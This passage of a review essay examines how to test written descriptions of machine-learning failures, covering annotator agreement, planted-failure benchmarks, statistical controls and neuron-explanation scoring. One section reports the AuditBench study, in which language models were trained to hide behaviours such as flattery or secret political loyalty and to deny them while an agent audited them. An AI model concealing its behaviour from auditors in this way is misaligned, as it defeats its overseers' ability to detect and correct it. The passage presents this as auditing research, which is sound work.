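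Two annotators judged whether descriptions meant the same thing, counting two as synonymous only if they would apply to exactly the same photos. "Children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" are different by this rule, because the second could also describe a photo in which the children aren't eating.

Both annotators marked 26 of the 120 pairs as synonymous, and only one annotator marked another 22, which implies a kappa between 0.57 and 0.59. Johnson and colleagues counted a pair as the same if either annotator did, which gave 48 pairs. If they had required both, only the 26 would have counted, and all three students could have agreed on at most 8 groups.

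The study's rules probably caused some of the disagreement too. Pilot participants could write whatever they liked, and some listed two patterns, such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The main study allowed only one, so two students who had both noticed both patterns might have written down different ones, and the researchers would have recorded a disagreement.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that such differences could be a strength, because a team could discuss several explanations for the same group. *VibE* (2025), by Yuan, Walker and colleagues, describes an engineer studying photos of burgers on which a food detector did badly. All the photos had other food in the background, such as bread and fries. The problem could have been the fries, the bread, both or neither. If the engineer had suspected the fries, a colleague who suspected the bread would have given them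 something else to check.

But a team that doesn't check its descriptions gains little from having three of them, and has more chances to act on a wrong one. Yuan and colleagues interviewed seven machine-learning engineers and found that they seldom tested their explanations and often went straight to changing the model, the data or the metrics.

Discussion can't replace testing the descriptions either. If 61% of descriptions are correct and people make mistakes independently, all three members of a team will be wrong about only 6% of groups. They will actually be wrong together more often, because the same misleading group can mislead all of them. Discussion won't reveal the mistake if the evidence against it is in photos that the algorithm left out. If the team tests all three descriptions, it should allow for the greater chance that one passes by luck.

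### Later studies and interactive tools

The experiment covers a narrow case. Its participants knew machine learning but had no special knowledge of the subject, and the photos showed easily recognisable things. Johnson and colleagues point out that doctors looking at scans that a model got wrong might notice features that students would miss. However, specialists may also have stronger expectations about what went wrong. The experiment used ResNet-18, which was already an old design in 2023. A current model would make fewer errors on these photos, and the remaining errors might be harder to describe or result from wrong labels.

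Several students asked to see more than the 20 photos in each group, for example to find out how well their description worked on other photos. Some newer tools let people do this. Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *VISLIX*, cite the experiment as a reason for building a tool that lets users search for errors, form their own groups and see how the model performs on them. Six experts in driver-assistance and self-driving systems each tried it for half an hour.

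One expert noticed snow in some of a car detector's errors, searched for "Car in the snow weather", and adjusted how closely results had to match. The resulting group contained 5 false detections and 8 missed cars. The tool reported a precision of 0.38 (the share of detections that were real cars) and a recall of 0.27 (the share of real cars that the model found) for this group. For the detector as a whole, the counts imply a precision of about 0.80 and a recall of about 0.78. The expert concluded that poor visibility and cars being covered by snow or branches could affect the model.

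The two figures imply that the group contained only three correct detections, so the large gap may not mean much. A bigger problem is how the tool finds correct detections. It searches written explanations of the errors, then adds correct detections that look similar to the errors it has found. A clearly visible car on a snowy road may not look similar enough to be included. The tool can therefore introduce the bias that Johnson and colleagues warned about into the test that should have detected it.

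A fair check of a description has to search for correct cases in the same way as errors. SemSlicer, the tool in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), looks for all the examples that fit a description, whether or not the model failed on them. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having language models propose descriptions before anyone has grouped the examples. Another model scores how well each case fits a description, including cases that the tested model got right. The method keeps a description if errors become more common as the fit improves. However, its default test looks for the steepest rise in errors within any short stretch of the scores, so a chance run of errors could lead it to accept a false description.

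Other user studies of such tools have mostly asked what people thought of them. In *HiBug2* (2025), all four participants preferred the new tool to its predecessor on every criterion, including coherence. In *Evalet* (2025), ten people looked for problems in a language model's stories and advertisements. They were more confident that they could fix the problems they found when the tool showed them judgements of short passages instead of one overall judgement (5.1 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). They also listed fewer problems (2.7 against 3.6 on average), but the difference wasn't significant. These results don't show whether the descriptions were correct.

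The nearest equivalent for language models compares a person's descriptions with those of models, rather than with another person's. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) collected 297 errors from tasks such as translation, mathematics and answering questions. One person described each error in their own words, and several language models did the same. Another model then judged whether each model's description matched the person's. This judge had agreed with a human judge on 85% to 90% of a small sample. The best models matched the person's description in about two thirds of cases. For GPT-4o, the figure ranged from 94% on turning pizza orders into structured data to 19% on questions from lifestyle forums.

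The person and the model barely agreed when they sorted the errors into types. Chirkova and colleagues measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. GPT-4o scored 0.14 on the real errors. It scored 0.73 on artificial ones, which the researchers had created by rewording descriptions from known types, so it could sort errors when the types were clear. The low score on real errors comes partly from the descriptions GPT-4o was sorting, a third of which didn't match the person's. People may also disagree with each other about the types, but the study can't show whether they do because it has only one person's account of each dataset.

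The 2023 experiment collected several unaided descriptions of the same errors and tested each description on matching cases. None of these later studies does both. A repeat would now also have to control what help participants get. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), a study of 71 people looking for faults in shopping assistants, found that participants frequently accepted an AI system's assessments and draft reports with little change. If three participants accept the same suggestion, their descriptions will agree only because they came from the same source.

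## Benchmarks with planted failures

When a model makes errors on its own, nobody knows the correct description of them in advance, so researchers have to check each proposed description afterwards. They can avoid this by planting the failure. They choose a group of inputs, train or alter a model to do badly on that group, run a discovery method, and score whether the method finds and names the group. They can repeat this test hundreds of times without human judges.

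### Domino's 1,235 settings

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built 1,235 tests, or "settings", from everyday photos, celebrity faces, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. These collections came with labels that could define a group. The researchers planted failures in three ways:

- **Rare groups** made up only 1% to 10% of their class in the training data.
- **Correlation groups** went against an association in the training data. If most bird photos show sky, a model may learn to report birds wherever there is sky, and go wrong on empty skies.
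- **Noisy-label groups** had wrong labels on 1% to 30% of their examples.

The researchers kept a trained model only if its accuracy was more than ten points lower on the planted group than elsewhere. A trained model can also have weak spots that nobody planted, and the benchmark doesn't credit a method for finding those, so the researchers also simulated models whose errors outside the planted group were random.

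They tested Domino, the algorithm behind the best descriptions in the students' experiment, on these settings. Domino works in three steps. First, it uses a model such as CLIP to turn images and phrases into lists of numbers (embeddings) in a shared space, where an image lies close to phrases that describe it.

Second, it groups the images by their embeddings and the model's errors. For image $i$, let $z_i$ be the embedding, $y_i$ the right answer and $\hat y_i$ the model's answer. Domino chooses the groups $S_j$ that maximise

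$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to similar errors and less to similar looks.

Third, Domino names each group. It averages the embeddings in the group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase $t$ that best matches the remainder:

$$\arg\max_t\; z_t\cdot(\bar z_{\text{group}}-\bar z_{\text{class}})$$

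Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of unusual bird photos would probably just be "bird".

Domino found 36% of the planted groups, while no earlier method found more than 23%. It also produced the exact name of the group, or a synonym, in 35% of settings. The 36% and 35% figures cover different tests, so they aren't evidence that Domino could name nearly every group it found. Eyuboglu and colleagues scored names only for the everyday photos and faces. On those images, Domino ranked the right name first among thousands of phrases for 34.7% of rare groups, 41.0% of correlation groups and 39.0% of noisy-label groups. The right name was in the top ten for about half of each kind (57.4%, 55.4% and 48.7%), but a practitioner would still have to work out which of the ten was right.

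The score for finding a group is *precision at 10*, the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered group that belong to the planted one. A method usually returns several groups, and only the best match counts. On photos with simulated models, Domino averaged 0.57. Replacing CLIP with a randomly weighted network still gave an average of about 0.34, so part of the score requires no understanding of the images. For correlation groups, grouping the photos by correct answer and model answer beat Domino's clustering. This makes sense because if a model reports birds in empty skies, most of its false alarms already belong to the planted group.

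Real models usually have more than one weakness. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) presents SpotCheck, which generates simple synthetic images and trains models to have known blind spots. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) reports that discovery methods struggled when a model had several blind spots. SpotCheck also scores false discoveries, which precision at 10 does not measure.

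### Scoring the sentence itself

Domino's naming score gives credit only for the planted name, even if another phrase is also true. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) made the description the main thing to score in *What could go wrong?*, and they call the task language-based error explainability. They start with a fixed list of sentences, such as "an image taken at night". A sentence describes a failure if its performance gap exceeds a margin. The margin is usually a fifth of the standard deviation of performance, so it can't exceed 0.1 when performance is measured from 0 to 1.

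Their methods split the images into easy and hard ones, cluster each set separately, and return three sentences for each hard cluster. Most of the methods look for sentences that fit the hard cluster better than the most similar easy one. Four measures score the result:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Hardness ratio | Share of a cluster's returned sentences that describe a real failure |
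| Coverage ratio | Share of a cluster's images that a returned sentence fits, averaged over its sentences |
| True positive rate | Share of all the failure sentences on the list that the method returned |
| Jaccard index | Failure sentences returned, divided by all sentences that either describe a failure or were returned |

(The coverage ratio measures how well a sentence fits its cluster, so it is closer to coherence than to the coverage of a codebook.)

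The simplest method returned the sentences closest to each hard cluster, without comparing them to easy images. It had the best coverage ratio, but on one collection of street scenes very few of its sentences described real failures. As with the students' descriptions, a good fit to the errors was poor evidence that the model had the weakness described.

Several methods also returned "foggy weather" and "rainy weather" for a model trained on clear daytime streets. Both descriptions matched the photos, and on the WD2 collection both described real failures. But on ACDC, which covers many kinds of weather and light, they fell just short of the required margin and counted as false. One likely reason is that ACDC contains so many difficult scenes that the model's average there is already low. As with the broccoli photos, whether a description counts as true depends on the comparison images.

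Comparing hard and easy clusters can also hide a failure. On ACDC, night scenes were hard for the model, but the comparison methods missed them because the nearest easy clusters also contained night scenes.

The list of sentences also affects the scores. When a language model wrote the list, it included "mesmerizing moonlight", "spellbound starlight" and "enigmatic night" as separate entries, so a method that returned only one of them lost credit for missing the others.

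*Discover, Explain, Improve* by Hua, Jin and colleagues (2023) provides a benchmark for language classifiers. It scores methods on whether they find groups of error-prone examples, explain them in terms people understand, and help improve the model.

### What newer methods reach

Domino groups errors first and describes them afterwards, which can produce phrases like "a photo of setup by banana". *HiBug2* reverses the order by having a language model that can read images propose properties such as lighting or background and tag every photo. The method then searches for combinations of tags where accuracy is low. Because the tags define each group, every group has a readable description.

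*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's errors in words taken from the model itself. The model is a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts readable concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then uses those predictions to choose its answer. CB-SLICE changes one predicted concept at a time to find which concepts most affect the answer. It clusters the model's errors by the model's confidence in those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which errors belong to it.

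Konforti and colleagues compared the methods on four image collections with known weak groups. The table gives precision at 10, followed by the share of the whole discovered group that belonged to the known weak group. All results are for the same type of concept bottleneck model.

| Collection | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
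| CelebA (faces) | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.41 / 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

CB-SLICE scores clearly higher on three of the four collections and slightly higher on MetaShift. The scores are average precisions, so they can't be compared with Domino's 36% to measure four years of progress. They also cover only eight known groups, two in each collection.

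Konforti and colleagues think CB-SLICE probably does better because it clusters only errors, while other methods also include images the model got right. Clustering only errors helps on the benchmark but could mislead a practitioner in the same way as the slice of missed stop signs. Drawing ten errors at random would be a useful baseline, since errors are already concentrated in the known groups.

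The evaluation compares CB-SLICE's descriptions with those of older methods through examples, but doesn't score them. Some of the older methods' descriptions are badly wrong. For one group of women's faces that the model misclassified, Domino's explanation was "man" and another method's was "native". Without a rate of correct descriptions, we can't tell whether CB-SLICE names failures correctly more often than Domino did in 2022.

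### Planted behaviours in language models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) apply the same design to language models in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions each model and makes ten predictions about its hidden behaviour. Another language model then judges whether any of the ten correctly describes it.

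With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model writes many varied openings, and the target continues them as plain text. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, since only one of the agent's ten predictions has to be right. Running the same agent on unaltered Llama would show how often its predictions match one of the 14 behaviours by chance.

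Success depended strongly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Half of the models learned it from 40,000 documents describing it, and half from example conversations showing it. With the best tool, the agent succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs for the two kinds of document-trained model, which differed in how they learned not to confess. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% for models trained on conversations. When continuing plain text, a document-trained model probably reproduces parts of the documents it learned from, so the agent can read a description of the behaviour in the output.

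*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a small amount of extra training on a fixed set of prompts and answers can expose a hidden behaviour, even if the investigator doesn't know what triggers it. The method still needs a comparison with other auditing tools.

### Failures that someone could already name

The main limit of all these benchmarks is that a planted failure can always be described, because someone chose it in words, or from labels that already had names, before the model failed on it. Eyuboglu and colleagues, for example, know that their groups are coherent because annotations define them. We can therefore infer little from a success rate of 36%, or even 100%, about failures that nobody had thought to name.

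In CB-SLICE's tests, the list of concepts for each collection includes the attribute behind at least one known weak group. For example, the researchers coloured most pairs of ones red in MNIST-Sum and then added "red" to the list. The method still has to pick the right concept, but the tests never use a list that lacks it.

Low scores are more informative than high ones. If a method misses groups with simple names in data chosen to contain them, it will probably do no better on a failure that has no obvious name. Eyuboglu and colleagues, who developed Domino, warn that a tool like it can give practitioners a false sense of security about failures it doesn't catch.

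The planted name may not be the best description of the failure. One known weak group in Waterbirds is land birds photographed over water, yet the model classified about 80% of them correctly. CB-SLICE linked one group of errors to the model misjudging the bird's size. About 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" in the data are waterbirds, rising to almost 100% near a lake. "Land birds on water that the model takes to be medium-sized" is probably a better description than the planted name, but both would score the same on the benchmark.

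CB-SLICE also found a failure in MNIST-Sum that nobody had planted. The model misread some threes on the right-hand side as twos. Konforti and colleagues suspect that particular ways of writing a three cause the error, but the concept list doesn't include them. The description "three on the right" would also cover the right-hand threes that the model reads correctly, so it may be too broad to predict the failure.

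Zhang and colleagues criticize the usual benchmarks for relying on simple associations in image classification, and offer one with annotated groups for object detection and segmentation. Theirs is closer to real use, but it still depends on annotators being able to describe each group in words.

### Shuffled groups as a control

A *negative control* is a group, such as a random set of photos, for which a method should return no description because there is nothing valid to describe. Most methods would fail this test because they always return something. Domino's formula always has a highest-scoring phrase, the methods of Csurka and colleagues return a fixed number of sentences per cluster, and CB-SLICE always picks some concepts.

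Researchers could also use the shuffled groups to set a threshold. They could run Domino's naming step on 1,000 random groups of the same size and accept a phrase for a real group only if its match score is higher than, say, 95% of the scores from the random groups. This would reject phrases for incoherent groups, but researchers would still have to check that the model fails on new cases that match the accepted phrases.

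Methods that search combinations of tags need a control for chance errors. HiBug2, for example, considers groups with as few as ten images. If a model is right 80% of the time regardless of the tags, and the search covers 1,000 groups of ten, about 33 groups will have an accuracy of 50% or less by chance, and each will still have a readable description.

Repantis and colleagues tested JANUS, a shuffling procedure that addresses this problem, with positive and negative controls. For the positive control, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer 160 questions about linked tables, including some questions that needed a long chain of lookups. The model got 65% of the long-chain questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the rest. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of them related to the long chains.

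The negative control used shuffled errors, so any remaining pattern was false. JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of simulated audits, depending on the dataset. A standard correction for testing many patterns, combined with the same check on held-out cases, did so in 1.4% to 1.6%. Using 1,000 shuffled comparisons instead of 100 reduced JANUS's worst rate from about 8.4% to 3.7%.

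A method can also pass a negative control by rarely reporting anything. In simulations, JANUS reliably detected a single real pattern (about 80% of the time) only when error rates differed by at least 36 percentage points. It confirmed nothing on two public benchmarks, but with samples of 150 and 115 questions, it could easily have missed real weaknesses.

### Adversarial perturbations as a control

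Shuffled groups contain no real failure. A harder control would contain a recurring failure that people can't see in the inputs. *Adversarial perturbations* come close. They are tiny changes to an image, usually invisible to people, that are calculated to make a model give a wrong answer. An altered photo of a dog still looks like a dog, so the description "photos of dogs" fits both the images that fail and those that don't.

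Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these perturbations exploit real patterns in the data. They call a feature $f$ *useful* if it correlates with the right answer $y$ (coded as +1 or −1), and *robustly useful* if it still does after the worst allowed change $\delta$ to the image:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\big]\ge\gamma$$

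with $\rho$ and $\gamma$ above zero. *Non-robust* features meet the first condition but not the second. They help on ordinary images, but a small change can reverse their meaning.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image until a model assigned it to another class, then labelled the image with that class. The new training set looked entirely mislabelled to people. A new model trained on it still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so it must have learned something predictive that people couldn't see.

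Nakkiran's reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), showed that other perturbations exploit only the quirks of one model. Ordinary perturbations fooled the target model 99.6% of the time and a newly trained model 52.1%. Nakkiran built perturbations that fooled the target 98.6% of the time but the new model only 0.8%. Training on ordinary perturbations with shifted labels gave 23.7% accuracy on normal test images, compared with 2.5% for Nakkiran's. Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features.

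Both kinds exist, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tell them apart by checking whether a perturbation also changes the answers of other models trained in the same way. They also applied small rotations, crops and colour changes to the altered images. Ordinary perturbations still produced the intended wrong answer about 95% of the time, whereas the answer reverted to the correct one about 86% of the time for perturbations built to affect only one model. The ordinary kind is therefore the better negative control, because its failures recur across models and persist after small changes to the image.

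Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features "incomprehensible", which may be too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses a study in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. But people who can choose the likely label from a list may still be unable to describe which images will fail, which is much harder.

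Researchers could use perturbations as a control by altering a random 10% of the photos in a test set and giving a discovery method the resulting errors. The selection would have to be random because, if most of the altered photos showed dogs, "dogs" would correctly predict failures. With random selection, the description "dogs on grass" would not predict failures on new photos, since the model would do no worse on dogs on grass than on anything else. The description "photos altered to fool this model" would be correct and predict the failures almost perfectly, but a coder couldn't apply it by looking at the photos.

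## Predicting new failures from a description

When nobody planted the failure, researchers can test a description by checking whether it predicts errors on new cases. They can search held-out data for matching cases and measure the error rate, as Johnson and colleagues did with the students' descriptions. They can also write new cases from the description and see whether the model fails. Or they can give a person or another model only the description and ask them to predict whether the tested model will fail on each new case.

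Searching held-out data gives an error rate for realistic inputs, but it may turn up too few matches for a rare failure. Writing new cases provides enough matches, but the error rate then depends on how hard the writer makes them. Asking for predictions tests the description's wording most directly, but it needs a control. Someone who knows that models struggle with long sums might predict those errors with any description, or with none. Researchers can measure the effect of such prior knowledge by giving some predictors a description of a different group of failures.

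### From 60% errors to 35%

Suppose a model gets 30% of the questions in a test set wrong. An algorithm picks a group of 20 questions, 12 of which the model got wrong (60%). Someone names the group "questions involving two time zones". A researcher then finds 40 new questions that match this description, and the model gets 14 of them wrong (35%).

The fresh questions give the fairer estimate, but not a precise one. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for an error rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ cases, with $z=1.96$:

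$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 14 errors in 40 questions, the interval runs from 22% to 50%, so questions about two time zones could be somewhat easier than average for this model or up to about 20 points harder. This is weak evidence of any failure mode, and the description would probably not meet the 20-point threshold that Johnson and colleagues used.

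The same formula isn't valid for the original 20 questions, because the algorithm chose them by their outcomes and the formula assumes no such selection. It gives a range of 39% to 78%, which would otherwise seem to rule out the average rate of 30%.

A group's measured error rate reflects both its true rate and luck. The groups with the highest measured rates tend to have had bad luck, which doesn't carry over to new cases, so their error rates usually fall back towards the average (*regression to the mean*). If an algorithm examines 200 separate groups of 20 questions, each with a true error rate of 30%, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will contain 12 or more errors.

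Error rates tend to regress toward the average even when the weakness is real. Suppose that true error rates vary between groups, with a standard deviation of about 7 points around an average of 30%. Knowing this is roughly equivalent to having already seen 12 errors in 40 questions from the group. Adding the group's actual 12 errors in 20 questions gives 24 in 60, so the best estimate of its true rate is 40%. A fall from 60% to 35% on new questions therefore doesn't prove the description wrong.

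More fresh cases would help, but the number needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. The researcher needs about 44 matching questions to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 50% from the average of 30%, and about 680 if the true rate is 35%.

The wording could also explain part of the fall. If the model fails only when the two time zones are on different dates, the description "two time zones" also covers many questions it answers correctly. To check this, the researcher can have the algorithm assign new questions to the group by similarity, without using the description. If the error rate stays high for those questions but not for questions that match the description, the group is real and the description is too broad.

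### Deciding which cases match

Someone had to code the fresh questions, which means deciding which ones involved two time zones. Some questions are borderline, such as one that mentions a flight from Paris to New York without asking about the time. Suppose there are 20 borderline questions and the model gets 6 of them wrong. The error rate on matching questions is 35% if the coder excludes all 20 and 33% if the coder includes them all. But a coder who knows the outcomes might count only the 6 failures as matches, which would raise the error rate to 43%. Coders therefore need to judge matches without knowing which questions the model got wrong.

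People who search for questions that match a description also need a reliability check, like coders applying any other code. Suppose two people search 400 unused questions and each finds 40 matches, but only 20 questions are on both lists. Their raw agreement is 90%, but their kappa is only 0.44. The check has to include the questions that neither person selected, because the agreement expected by chance can't be calculated without them.

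Coders who don't know the outcomes can still hide a real failure by choosing the wrong cases. If a model gets 30% of all questions wrong, and half of the tenth that match the description, it gets about 28% of the others wrong. If only half the questions a coder selects match the description, the measured error rate would be about 39% instead of 50%. A lower error rate than predicted may therefore mean that the failure is real but the description is vague.

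### Testing lists of weaknesses on held-out questions

In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whole lists of written weaknesses this way. They produced the lists from 4,000 problems in MATH, a mathematics dataset, and tested them on another 1,000.

EvalTree, their own method for producing such a list, first has a language model name the skill each problem requires. It then clusters similar skills, divides each cluster into smaller ones until it reaches single problems, and has the language model name every branch of the resulting tree. A branch goes on the list if the tested model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold on that branch and on all its sizeable sub-branches. This keeps "algebra" off the list when the tested model only has trouble with abstract algebra.

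Zeng and colleagues test each branch for significance at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. Some branches may look weak only by chance, so the held-out problems are an essential check.

GPT-4o mini decided which held-out problems matched each weakness by answering yes or no to whether the solution required the skill. By default, the same model also names EvalTree's branches, so it may interpret a skill the same way in both steps when a person would interpret it differently. Having two people judge a few hundred of the same problem-skill pairs would show how much the scores depend on GPT-4o mini's judgments.

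EvalTree found weaknesses with lower held-out accuracy than two earlier methods did, on both MATH and a collection of real chat requests. This result is fairly strong because one of the earlier methods, TextDiff, had the unfair advantage of choosing its weaknesses with the same matching procedure that the test used.

The accuracy figures for single weaknesses are less certain. Across TextDiff's ten descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B, the model's accuracy ranged from 11% on "complex trigonometric equations and identities" to 60% on matrices and determinants. The lower figure was reported as 11.11%, which could be one correct answer out of nine. The 95% interval would then be 2% to 44%.

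The comparison also reintroduces some regression to the mean. Each method produces different lists at different thresholds, and for each minimum list length, Zeng and colleagues report the lowest accuracy on the test problems among lists at least that long. The lowest of several noisy results is usually low partly by chance, so the true accuracies are probably somewhat higher. A method that produces more lists also has more chances of a low score.

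In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues placed new problems in the tree by similarity. Accuracy on those that landed in weak branches was generally below the threshold, even when the tree came from MATH and the new problems came from a separate collection of college mathematics. This is good evidence that the groups are real, but it doesn't test the descriptions, because the procedure never used them to place a problem.

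A description can also predict bad results that don't reflect a flaw in the model. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, EvalTree found that GPT-4 ranked surprisingly low on a group of requests about inclusive and ethical communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied. The description might well predict where GPT-4 would lose more votes, but retraining GPT-4 to win those votes would be a mistake.

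### Writing new cases from the description

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced MultiMon, an early example of a system that writes new cases to find failures in image generators. Many generators at the time used CLIP to turn a prompt into numbers before drawing the image. If CLIP gave "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" nearly the same numbers, the generator was likely to get at least one wrong.

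MultiMon searched collections of captions for pairs that CLIP treated as similar but another language model treated as different. GPT-4 read 150 such pairs and described the failures they had in common, such as ignoring negation or quantities. From each description, it then wrote 82 new pairs that should cause the same failure.

GPT-4 produced 14 descriptions. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs were similar enough for CLIP to confuse. High similarity doesn't guarantee a wrong image, so Tong and colleagues also generated images for 100 new pairs and labelled them by hand. At least one image was wrong for 80% of these pairs.

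As a baseline, they had GPT-4 describe random pairs of captions and write new prompts in the same way. Only 20% of the resulting pairs produced a wrong image, as judged by labellers who didn't know which system each pair came from. The descriptions based on real failures were clearly more useful, but some of the difference may come from how similar the prompts were. Two prompts that differ by a single word, such as "few" and "many", are probably harder to tell apart whatever the description. A stricter baseline would use pairs that were equally close in wording but didn't fit any of the 14 descriptions.

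The examples also supplied information that the language models lacked. When Tong and colleagues asked the models for likely failures without showing them any pairs, their answers included only 2 of the 14, and on average 29% of the new pairs counted as successful on the CLIP measure.

The wording of a description also affected how well it predicted new failures. Three language models described some of the same failures, and GPT-4 wrote new pairs from each model's descriptions. The average success rate was 83% with Claude's descriptions, 80% with GPT-4's and 70% with GPT-3.5's. Results were also worse when GPT-3.5 wrote the pairs instead of GPT-4, so a success rate depends on both the description and who writes the pairs.

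Tong and colleagues could steer MultiMon towards a topic such as self-driving. When they searched only for relevant captions, it produced five descriptions, four with success rates above 95% and one at 41%. When they kept the original descriptions and asked for driving-related prompts, 75% of the new pairs succeeded and 95% were on topic, as judged by GPT-3.5. One prompt about a car stopping for a red light produced a video in which the car didn't stop. These were failures to draw or film what the prompt described, so they don't predict how a self-driving car would behave. The generators also date from 2023, and current ones may handle many of these prompts correctly.

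MultiMon wrote its descriptions from failures alone, whereas *ProbeLLM* also uses nearby correct answers. The model that writes the descriptions receives a few typical failures from each larger cluster and some from its edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. For example, if the tested model fails on flights that cross midnight but succeeds on a nearly identical daytime flight, the comparison shows that "two time zones" is too broad a description of the failure.

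This helps more when the nearest success closely resembles the failure. The search tries only 100 questions per benchmark, so the nearest question the model answers correctly may differ from the failed one in several ways, any of which could explain the different result.

ProbeLLM's high error rates don't show that its descriptions predict failures, because it generates the questions before any description exists. Its search is also designed to concentrate on areas where the model has already failed. When the search started from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B got 86% of the generated questions wrong.

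Five annotators gave the descriptions average scores of about 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness and 4.5 for usefulness. But they saw failures from the same clusters, so they judged how well each description fitted known cases. ProbeLLM already has the parts needed to test whether a description predicts new failures. Its question writer would receive only the description and write, say, 40 questions that match it and 40 similar ones that don't. If the tested model failed equally often on both sets, the description would not have identified what causes the failures.

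New questions also need correct reference answers. The annotators accepted the reference answer for about 94% of ProbeLLM's questions. If a model appears to fail on 30 out of 100 questions and 6 of the reference answers are wrong, those wrong answers could account for up to a fifth of the apparent failures.

Some descriptions also propose a cause for the failure, which would remain untested even if they predicted new failures well. One ProbeLLM description attributes database designs that store a book's author in two places to the model copying common templates without checking the rules. New design tasks can show whether the duplication recurs, but not whether copying templates causes it.

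### Predicting from the description alone

Researchers who study the internal activity of language models have the most experience with predicting from a description alone. A *neuron* is a unit in a network that produces a number, its activation, for each word or part of a word in a text. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe when neurons in the older GPT-2 activate. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activation on every word of a text from the description alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

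OpenAI's post of the same title reports that the researchers did this for all 307,200 neurons and that GPT-4's explanations were still worse than people's. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its explanations after seeing how the neurons responded to them. Someone describing a model's failures could similarly write a few cases where the model should fail if the description is right, and test the model on them before finalizing it.

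*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) showed that a description can get a high simulation score despite a serious mistake. The score uses ten texts, five that activate the neuron strongly and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test will reveal the mistake only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%.

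They therefore wrote sentences containing words that fit each description, and separately looked for text that activated the neuron. They tested 300 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the words that fitted its description, and only 50% of the words it responded to fitted the description. For example, one neuron described as "days of the week" did not activate on a sentence containing "Thursday".

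Among these neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new test, so a higher score was no reason to trust one of these descriptions over another. The score may still be useful across a wider range of neurons, since all 300 came from the top 0.6% and a correlation is usually weaker within such a narrow range.

Failure descriptions need the same kind of test. As with the stop signs in snow, the test has to include cases that match the description but that the model gets right. A random sample of the model's successes may contain very few such cases.

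Huang, Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects their descriptions implied. For example, if a neuron represents years, replacing its activation on "2023" with its activation on another year should change how the model completes "The year after 2023 is". They found little or no effect. A description can therefore predict when a neuron is active without identifying anything a developer could usefully change.

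Newer tests replace the prediction of every activation with a simpler matching task.

| Test | What the scoring model receives | What it has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A description and a text | How strongly each word activates the neuron |
| Detection | A description and several texts | Which texts contain something that activates it |
| Fuzzing | A description and texts with some words marked | Whether the marked words are the ones that activate it |
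| Choosing a description | Activating texts and ten descriptions | Which description belongs to the texts |

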